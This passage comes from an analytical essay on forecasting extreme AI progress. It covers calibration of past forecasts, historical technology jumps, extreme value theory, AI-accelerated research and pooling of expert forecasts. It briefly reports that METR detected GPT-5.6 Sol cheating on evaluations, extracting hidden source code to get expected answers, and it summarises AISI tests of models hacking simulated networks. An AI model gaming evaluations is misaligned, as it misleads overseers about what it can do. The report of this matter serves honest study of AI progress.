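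Extending the January numbers with a normal curve on the log scale gives a 0.9% chance of exceeding 100 hours, and the heavier-tailed Laplace curve gives 3.9%. The January forecast therefore implied that Cotra's best guess in March was very unlikely. But this only shows that Cotra's view changed, since the outcome is not yet known. Checking even the 80th percentile depends on the longer tasks that METR added in November.

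Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 look better calibrated. In January, Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, one that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), an August review on Cotra's blog, scores all ten. By then, AI had arguably managed one of the five 20% tasks, producing research worthy of a top mathematics journal. It had not managed the other four, which included planning a wedding for 100 guests and making a short film good enough for a festival.

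One success in five matches a 20% forecast, though more than four months remained and Cotra thought the film forecast might also come true. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. A forecaster's central forecast can therefore be too slow even when the tail is accurate, at least at the 20% level.

### Missed medians and failed tails

The table separates the forecasts for which a result beyond the 95th percentile is well established from those for which it isn't.

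| Forecast | What happened | Beyond the 95th percentile? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH, June 2022 | 50.3%, against 12.7% expected | Yes |
| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2022 | About 68%, against 57.1% expected | Yes, but the interface limited the range |
| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2023 | Far outside the forecast distribution | Yes |
| Superforecasters' first forecast, MATH, 2024 | 69.6% by June 2023, against a 95th percentile of 55% | Yes |
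| Superforecasters, Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened, at a stated 2.3% | Yes, in terms of the arrival date |
| Superforecasters' later forecasts, three benchmarks | Results they had given 7% to 20% | No |
| Tournament experts, four AI results | Results they had given 9% to 44% | No |
| LEAP, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro | Far above the medians | Unknown, since LEAP asked only for quartiles |
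| Cotra, time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra now expects a much longer horizon | Unknown, since Cotra stated no 95th percentile |

All five clear failures involve mathematics or exam questions and come from forecasts made in 2021 or 2022. Minerva alone accounts for much of the miss in two of them. The sample is too narrow to estimate a surprise rate, and none of the forecasts stated a 99th percentile.

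### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's creators (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The two raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd gives 70% to 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%.

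*AI 2027* was too slow in some respects. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the scenario's timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error. The scenario can't be used to test a percentile, because it describes a single likely path without giving the probability that events would move at least as fast. It does show that a well-informed forecast could be too aggressive at a time when most panels were too cautious.

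Another group's medians were close to right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected human-level AI by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
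| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median FrontierMath forecast looks accurate partly because many respondents had already seen a jump in the best score when they answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The survey's organisers found that forecasts made afterwards were much higher.

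Older records are mixed too. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of AI publications, but Prieto detected no overall bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 352 AI researchers' predictions about 32 milestones with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

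Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also overestimated progress in some technologies, so a rule of expecting more progress than they did would have made those forecasts worse. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024, superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

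Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules' success is therefore weak evidence about jumps. For MATH in 2022, assuming no change would have given a forecast of 6.9%, which was even further from the result than the forecasters' predictions.

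Surprising cases also attract more attention than ordinary ones. If the tournament's 38 resolved questions were independent and the forecasts calibrated, there would be a 59% chance that at least one result landed in the top 2.3% of its distribution. An article about only that result would make the forecasters look worse than they were. The choice of milestones also matters. Cotra notes that people choose milestones partly because they are easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Todd emphasises mathematics and revenue, where progress was fastest, but he also credits forecasters with correctly expecting no large effects on employment or economic output so far.

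### Narrow tails or a misplaced centre

AI progress can exceed a forecast's range because the range is too narrow or because all of it is too low. Widening the range corrects the first error but also extends the forecast further toward slow progress. Raising the whole range corrects the second, and it moves the slow end up too.

The superforecasters' misses on AI in the tournament look more like the result of centres set too low than of ranges that were too narrow. If the forecasts followed normal curves, the four results were 0.8, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 standard deviations above the superforecasters' centres. Ranges that were only too narrow would tend to produce misses on both sides, but these are all on one side and broadly similar in size. Progress was also faster than the experts' centres on all four questions, but by an average of only 0.7 standard deviations. However, if a single cause drove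 all four results, they would fall on the same side even of reasonable centres.

Steinhardt's comparison of forecasts for MATH in 2024 helps to separate the two errors. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. The experts did better, despite their narrower range, because their centre was higher. Steinhardt had almost the same median as the experts, 80.7% against 80%, but a 95th percentile of 97.5% instead of 95%. Metaculus gave a 7% chance of exceeding that. A higher centre and a longer tail therefore both helped, and Steinhardt attributes the longer tail to practice in calibration. The comparison is only suggestive, because it uses one crowd's later forecast in place of the actual result.

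The evidence that ranges were too narrow is clearer on the slow side, where results fell below the median forecast. In Prieto's data, more of these results fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. A calibrated forecaster would see four times as many results between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. So the same people who underestimated benchmarks gave ranges that were too narrow when they overestimated something else.

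Several habits could lower forecasters' median estimates of progress. A participant in two of the contests suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had anchored less informed forecasters. Todd admits to treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 10% to 20% would be closer. Some forecasters also seem to stop following a trend when they look further ahead. LEAP's experts stayed close to the long-run trend for the end of 2026, but their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030, whereas the trend reaches eight hours in August 2027 from the same 1.5-hour record. Medians can also change quickly. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

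Todd's main explanation for both errors is that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between the faster and slower trends. That can be a sensible best guess, but it is a bad basis for a tail, because the range has to be wider when the forecaster is unsure which trend is right.

Two trends for METR's 80% time horizon lead to 11 and 33 hours by May 2027. Suppose a forecaster thinks the trends are equally likely to be correct, and that the result will typically differ from the correct trend by a factor of 1.5 either way. A single normal curve on the log scale, centred halfway between the trends at 19 hours and only wide enough for that error, has a 95th percentile of 37 hours and a 99th of 49. Keeping both trends in the forecast, with a 50% chance for each, raises the 95th percentile to about 55 hours and the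 99th to 76.

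## What evidence can a judgment about a rare jump rest on?

Allowing for two possible trends widens a forecast considerably, but neither trend includes a sudden jump. To allow for one, a forecaster must judge how likely a jump is in a given year and how large it would be. Evidence comes from the history of technology, recent AI results, the statistics of extreme events and models of automated research. The same evidence can matter a lot for a 1% forecast and hardly at all for a 5% forecast, or the reverse.

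### Why 5% and 1% are different questions

Suppose a jump has a 3% chance of happening in any year, and that a year with a jump brings more progress than almost any year without one. The fastest 1% of outcomes then consists entirely of jumps, roughly the largest third of them. The fastest 5% contains all the jumps plus roughly the top 2% of ordinary years. The 99th percentile therefore depends mainly on how large jumps are, and the 95th on how fast AI can progress without one.

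We can quantify this using METR's time horizon, which doubles about 1.9 times a year at its long-run pace. Suppose ordinary years vary around that figure with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Suppose also that a jump adds a median of 4 doublings, or just over two years of progress, and that about two thirds of jumps add between 2.4 and 6.6 doublings.

| Yearly chance of a jump | 95th percentile of a year's progress | 99th percentile |
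|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 doublings | 3.0 doublings |
| 1% | 2.7 doublings | 3.5 doublings |
| 3% | 2.9 doublings | 6.9 doublings |
| 10% | 5.9 doublings | 9.5 doublings |

Raising a jump's probability from 1% to 3% nearly doubles the 99th percentile but hardly changes the 95th. The upper quartile is 2.2 doublings whether that probability is zero or 3%, so a curve fitted to an expert's quartiles can't recover what the expert believes about jumps. A facilitator who needs a 99th percentile would do better to ask separately how likely a jump is and how large it would be.

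### How often technologies have jumped

The largest collection of past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020. For each measure of a technology, such as the height of the tallest structure, they fitted a linear or exponential trend to the earlier records and calculated how many years ahead of it each new record came. They counted a record at least ten years ahead as a discontinuity and one at least a hundred years ahead as a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

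Of the 88 discontinuities found in 38 trends, only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the trends (32%) and came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

The 32% is too high to use as a base rate because the researchers were deliberately looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching online for images of abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts therefore treats the result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, an assumption considered in the discussion of that post, the share would be 8%.

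Converting these counts into a yearly chance for AI is harder still. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives rates for large, robust discontinuities of 0.1% per trend per year and 1.4% per new data point. The rates differ because some of the trends went decades or centuries between records. If an AI measure has ten new records a year, a 1.4% chance at each one comes to 13% a year, more than a hundred times the 0.1% rate. With the jump sizes assumed earlier, the 99th percentile would be about 3 doublings at 0.1% a year and about 10 at 13%.

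AI Impacts' size categories don't carry over to AI either. The smallest is a ten-year jump, which at one doubling every 196 days would multiply the time horizon by about 400,000, from 12 hours to nearly 5 million. Even that category leaves out every jump that an AI developer is likely to plan for. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the two AI trends it examined, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image-recognition contest. But Grace mentions a chess program that was four years ahead of the trend in 2008, and says that AlexNet, the neural network that won the image contest in 2012, was a few years ahead. AlexNet's lead is uncertain because the contest had only two years of earlier data. Still, a safety planner would want to know about a jump of either size.

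Ratios are easier to compare across technologies. The Pyramid of Djoser was 4.8 times as tall as any earlier structure, and the steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The first non-stop Atlantic flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 times as high as the previous record. Nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful by weight as earlier explosives. A fivefold gain took centuries on the slow trends of the past, but at the current pace of METR's horizon it takes only 15 months. These cases therefore show that gains of this size happen in a single step, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often to expect them in AI.

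The count also depends on the trend that researchers extrapolate. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve whose growth rate was rising. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks AI progress is accelerating will see fewer jumps in the record than one who expects steady doublings, and should forecast more progress in ordinary years.

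Narrow measures seem to jump more often than broad ones. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. By analogy, one benchmark should jump more often than an index of many, so a forecast for a single test needs a longer tail. But the analogy is loose, and Grace hadn't yet checked whether broader trends are smoother in general.

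Some historical jumps came from steady progress on another measure. Aeroplanes in 1903 flew at about the speed that the fastest ocean liners would reach in 1909, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved steadily until 1919, when the first plane crossed without stopping and broke the liners' record by a wide margin. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to beat the speed record by far. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. For AI, this is a reason to look at graded measures of progress whenever a system passes a test that its predecessors failed.

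### Recent AI gains and their pass marks

The faster pace that Epoch AI found since 2024 is a change in the growth rate, not a jump, so it mainly affects the forecast for ordinary years. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months, then cut this to 4.7 months in February 2026. A year at the second rate contains about 2.6 doublings, one more than at the first. Anyone still using the November estimate would therefore find progress about eight months ahead of their forecast after an ordinary year.

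Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is a better candidate for a jump. METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, about double the previous record, but it tested an early version from February or March. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* estimates 4.6 hours for the launch version, based on how earlier models' time horizons related to their scores on AECI, Anthropic's own index of many benchmarks. If the early version came two months after the previous record-holder, and the trend is one doubling every 196 days, the early version was about five months ahead of the trend and the launch version about eight. With the 2025 doubling time of 135 days, they were about three and five months ahead. Mythos Preview therefore looks like a real but moderate jump, well short of a year's progress.

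Mythos Preview's results looked much more dramatic on AISI's tests. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. But it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In another post, AISI calls the gains from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "jumps". The step counts suggest that, on this test at least, a moderate gain was enough for a model to finish for the first time.

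The sharpest contrast between models so far is on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's result as 12 successes in 12 attempts. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

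Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on two sets of hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often, but the gain was far smaller than a move from never succeeding to always succeeding.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
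| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

A long chain of steps can magnify gains like these. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must work, and a model has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each. It then completes the attack about 1% of the time. If its log-odds on every step rise by 2.3, the largest gain in the table, it succeeds at each step about 98% of the time and completes the attack about 60% of the time.

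It would not explain 12 successes in a row, which have a probability below 1% at that success rate. The gain on Zero Energy's own steps may have been larger than on Irregular's tests, or the models may have got better at retrying failed steps. The result therefore seems to combine a large underlying gain with the effect of a pass mark. Nobody can convert it into years of progress, because Zero Energy is new and has no earlier trend. It is good evidence that consequences can change abruptly from one model to the next, but a forecaster can't use it to decide how long the tail of capability should be.

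### Extreme value theory and the Meuse

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that estimates events rarer than any in the data. Its most useful result here is that for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold follow nearly the same family of curves. If u is the threshold and q the chance of exceeding it, the level with a smaller chance p of being exceeded is:

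x(p) = u + (s/k)[(p/q)^(−k) − 1]

The scale of the excesses is s, in the same units as u, and k is the shape of the tail. When k is positive, the tail is heavy and enormous values are possible, whereas a negative k puts a maximum at s/|k| above the threshold. As k approaches zero, the formula becomes u + s × ln(q/p). The table shows how far each level lies above u when q is 10% and s is one doubling.

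| Chance of exceeding the level | k = −0.5 | k near 0 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 doublings | 0.7 doublings | 0.8 doublings |
| 1% | 1.4 doublings | 2.3 doublings | 4.3 doublings |
| 0.1% | 1.8 doublings | 4.6 doublings | 18 doublings |

The shape parameter k hardly matters at 5%, because that level is close to the threshold. At 1%, raising k from near zero to 0.5 adds two doublings, or more than a year of progress, so a forecaster needs a good estimate of k to use the formula at that level.

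Hydrologists have the same difficulty with rare floods. In July 2021, the Meuse reached its highest measured flow at Borgharen, near the Dutch border. The simulation that the Dutch authorities use to set flood defences had produced 50,000 years of summer flows without exceeding that level. In *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024) instead combined river measurements with expert judgment to estimate the flow that the Meuse exceeds on average once in 1,000 years.

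Seven experts spent a day answering questions about the river's tributaries. They had maps, soil data and rainfall statistics, but not the measured flows. For each of ten tributaries, they gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the flow exceeded once in 10 years and the flow exceeded once in 1,000. The 10-year flow served as the seed question because measurements give a fairly reliable answer. The experts' accuracy on it determined how much weight their 1,000-year answers received.

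Only two of the seven experts passed the statistical test of accuracy. Most guessed too low, and the true 10-year flow was usually above their 95th percentile. The experts also disagreed considerably about the tail. The most accurate expert's 1,000-year flows were between 1.6 and 7 times the 10-year flows, depending on the tributary, while the second most accurate used a factor of 2 for every tributary.

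Rongen and colleagues then fitted an extreme value curve to each tributary. They scored each candidate curve on how well it matched the yearly maximum flows on record, how well its 1,000-year flow agreed with the experts' weighted answer, and how plausible its shape was, given other rivers. They gave the most weight in the final estimate to curves that did well on all three. Used alone, the measurements were informative only about fairly common floods, while the experts' answers narrowed the uncertainty only for extreme ones. Combining the two gave the most plausible results. This shows that experts can usefully supplement data in a tail, although nobody can check a 1,000-year flow directly.

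Each tributary had only 30 to 70 yearly maxima, too few to determine the shape of the tail, so the hydrologists had to use information from elsewhere. They limited the shape to the equivalent of k between −0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.1. Large collections of rainfall records from around the world support similar values.

AI has much less data. METR's time horizons go back to models released in 2019, so there are only about seven yearly values. Counting individual models gives more data points, but METR added only a little over twenty models between March 2025 and May 2026, many of which set no record. METR also warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, so two small steps with a missing model between them can look like one large step. Some of the measurements are also doubtful. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators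 treated cheating. They detected cheating more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Thirty releases are far too few to estimate k precisely if only 10% of them exceed the threshold. The standard error of k is roughly (1 + k)/√n in large samples, where n is the number of values above the threshold. With three such values and a true k of zero, the standard error is about 0.6, so estimates anywhere from −1 to 1 would be unsurprising. With s at one doubling, the 1% level would be 0.9 doublings above the threshold if k were −1 and 9 doublings above it if k were 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take a hundred values above the threshold, or about a thousand releases. Even a thousand wouldn't be enough if the growth rate changed along the way, because the early releases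 would come from a different process.

A forecaster could follow the Meuse study and fill the gap with expert judgment and a plausible range for k. But AI has no equivalent of the worldwide rainfall records, and AI Impacts' collection of technologies is a poor substitute because its researchers chose trends that were likely to jump. The seed questions would also have to be about future progress, since AI experts already know the past records. For now, the formula is most useful as a consistency check. An expert's 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles imply a value for k, and a facilitator can ask whether the expert believes the tail is that heavy or that light.

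Rongen (2024), in *Evidence-Based Expert Judgment in Flood Risk*, found that experts gave credible answers when asked at what flow at least one dike along the Rhine would fail. When they estimated individual dike sections and failure mechanisms instead, the combined result for the whole system was not credible, because small errors in the tails had large effects. This counts against building a 1% forecast for AI from separate tail estimates for chips, spending and algorithms without also asking about the total.

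### AI that speeds up AI research

Past data can't show how fast AI will progress if AI systems take over much of the research. The best relevant measurements come from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put the company's rate of improvement at about twice its historical level. That estimate is based on AECI scores for Anthropic's models, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the low end is much less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

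The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration is a measurement artefact.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Lorica considers the central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

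In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, compares METR's estimate with its own simulations. The group infers that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is 80% of a doubling on a log scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had a chance of less than 4% in even the group's most aggressive simulation.

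That would put the outcome beyond the simulation's 95th percentile, but only if the measurement is right. METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, so if AI's share were 80%, its contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4 times. A speed-up of 1.2 times would have been much less surprising.

Lifland and colleagues updated their simulation by filtering it. The model generates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about quantities such as how much AI helps researchers. They kept only the futures that matched METR's estimate and looked at what happened next in those. This method is sound if the model is roughly right, but when fewer than 4% of futures match, the new forecast rests on the most extreme assumptions, which the modellers had least reason to specify carefully. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for why the model had not predicted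 the speed-up, but reached no strong conclusion.

The results vary considerably with the method. The milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Keeping only the futures that match the 1.7 figure gives a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, because growth between the two points is then slower than in most of the matching futures. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. A single model's 5th percentile leaves out doubt about the model itself, and here the medians from different methods span at least 16 months. Most of the methods point to 2027, but this agreement is weaker support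 than it appears because several of them rely on data from Anthropic.

All of this evidence is about faster progress rather than a jump, though faster progress could still lead to one. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 historical trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who believes AI research has accelerated should raise the chance of a jump as well as the forecast for an ordinary year.

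The faster rate alone has its largest effect on the 5% forecast (the 95th percentile). In the earlier example with a 3% chance of a jump, if the forecaster thinks next year's ordinary progress is equally likely to run at the old pace or at twice that pace, the 95th percentile rises by more than half, from 2.9 doublings to 4.6. The 99th rises by only about a sixth, from 6.9 to 8.0, because it still depends mostly on the size of a jump.

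## How should the tails of several experts be combined?

Experts will weigh the evidence on jumps and acceleration differently, so a planner who consults several of them gets different tails. The planner needs a pooling rule to combine these into one forecast, and the choice of rule can affect the forecast more than any single expert's answer.

*Quantile averaging* takes the average of the experts' values at each percentile, while the *linear pool* averages their probabilities for each value. Suppose two experts forecast how far from its current trend AI's time horizon will be in a year. Both give bell curves with a standard deviation of one doubling, one centred on the trend and the other four doublings above it.

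| Forecast | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1.6 doublings | 2.3 doublings |
| Second expert | 5.6 doublings | 6.3 doublings |
| Quantile averaging | 3.6 doublings | 4.3 doublings |
| Linear pool | 5.3 doublings | 6.1 doublings |

The linear pool's 99th percentile is the value that the two experts give, on average, a 1% chance of exceeding. The first expert gives almost no chance to anything that high, so the second must give about a 2% chance of exceeding it. The two rules differ by 1.7 doublings, or more than a factor of three in time horizon.

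With ten experts, five on each side, the results are the same. Removing any one expert moves the 99th percentile by about 0.2 doublings under quantile averaging and by less than 0.1 under the linear pool.

### Is disagreement part of the uncertainty?

Cooke (2022) argues in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that quantile averaging hides disagreement. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, which in the example is 1 + 4 = 5. Quantile averaging gives a variance of 1, and would still give 1 if the second expert's curve were centred on 40 doublings instead of four. In an example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Quantile averaging produces a range of 5 to 6,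 which both experts consider very unlikely.

Cooke tested quantile averaging and the equally weighted linear pool on 49 expert studies with known answers. At the 5% level, the calibration test rejected quantile averaging in 28 studies and the linear pool in two. At the stricter 0.1% level, it rejected quantile averaging in 15 studies and the linear pool in one.

Quantile averaging may perform poorly partly because of the scale on which the values are averaged. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the linear pool was close to the true figure of 200. A few very high guesses can pull up an average of raw values, and averaging logarithms limits this effect. In the time-horizon example, the experts' 99th percentiles are 5 and 80 times the trend value. Averaging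 them in hours gives 43 times the trend value, while averaging them in doublings gives 20 times. The linear pool gives 66 times on either scale.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argue for averaging quantiles. Both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a lower variance. On economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, it outperformed averaging probabilities (the linear pool), both when the linear pool was too narrow and when it was too wide. Those economists forecast the same quantities repeatedly from much the same data, so their differences may be mostly noise, which an analyst should average away.

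The linear pool also has a mathematical problem: it is generally too wide, even if every expert is calibrated. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) analyses this problem. Suppose next year's progress is the sum of a gain from chips and a gain from algorithms, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. One expert knows the first gain exactly and the other knows the second. Both give calibrated forecasts with a standard deviation of one doubling, because each is uncertain about only one gain. Averaging their medians combines what they know and reduces the typical error to about 0.7 doublings. But the linear pool has a standard deviation of about 1.2, because it counts the differences in their knowledge as extra uncertainty. Quantile averaging gives 1.0, which is still too wide.

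Now suppose both experts state ranges half as wide as they should. Quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 0.5, too narrow for an error of 0.7, while the linear pool gives about 0.9. The pool's extra width partly compensates for overprecision, which is common, as the surprise rates in Cooke's database show. It can't correct for something all the experts overlook, because the extra width comes from disagreement between them.

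In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton (2023) treats the choice between the rules as dependent on context in forecasting epidemics. For the fast tail of AI progress, the linear pool seems the better default, because AI experts disagree widely about how progress works and their ranges are probably too narrow. Quantile averaging suits interpolation between forecasts, a use Cooke also recommends. An analyst who has one expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2029 can average the percentiles of the two to estimate 2028. A linear pool of the two could be wider than the 2029 forecast.

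The same choice arises when experts state probabilities. If one expert gives a 1% chance of a jump and another gives 10%, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the first method. That method is right if the planner thinks one of the two experts is correct but has no idea which.

### What the median does to a minority

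Many surveys report the median of the experts' answers instead. AI Impacts used the median to combine forecasts of AI timelines purely for convenience, since it is the same whether the analyst takes it over probabilities or over years. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when experts are independent and well calibrated.

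The median is much less suitable when a minority expects something that the majority rules out. In the earlier model of a year's progress, an ordinary year has about 1.9 doublings and a jump adds a median of four more. Suppose eight of ten experts give no chance of a jump and two give a 10% chance.

| Pooling rule | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the stated percentiles | 2.7 doublings | 3.0 doublings |
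| Quantile averaging | 3.3 doublings | 4.3 doublings |
| Linear pool | 2.8 doublings | 5.9 doublings |

The median 99th percentile equals the majority's estimate, and it would stay the same if the minority expected a jump ten times as large. It is still 3.0 doublings when four experts hold the minority's view, but it rises to 9.5 when six do. Over the same change, the linear pool's 99th percentile rises only from 7.5 to 8.4, because the average probability of a jump goes from 4% to 6%.

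The table also shows that quantile averaging doesn't always give the shorter tail. Its 95th percentile is higher than the linear pool's because it gives a fifth of the weight to the minority's value of 5.9 doublings. The panel's average probability of a jump is only 2%, so the pool's 95th percentile still reflects ordinary years.

### Weighting experts by their record

All three rules can weight experts equally, but Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure.

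The organisers first choose the seed questions. The best seed questions ask experts to predict something in their own field that will be known soon after the session. Questions about past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. The original advice was to use eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. Experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each question.

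The *calibration score* is the probability, according to the chi-square test described earlier, that a perfectly calibrated expert would by chance do at least as badly as the expert being scored. With ten seed questions, the highest possible score is 0.83. The expert in the earlier example, with four surprises in ten questions, scores 0.10, and a fifth surprise would lower that to 0.014.

The *information score* rewards distributions that are concentrated rather than spread evenly. For each question, it is:

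Σ fₖ ln(fₖ / rₖ)

Here fₖ is the probability the expert gives to interval k (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%), and rₖ is the share of the question's full range that the interval covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. The analyst averages this score over all the seeds.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and is zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. Suppose a cautious expert scores 0.83 for calibration and 0.55 for information, while a bolder one scores 0.10 and 1.14. The products are about 0.46 and 0.11, so the cautious expert gets 80% of the weight. The final forecast is a linear pool with these weights.

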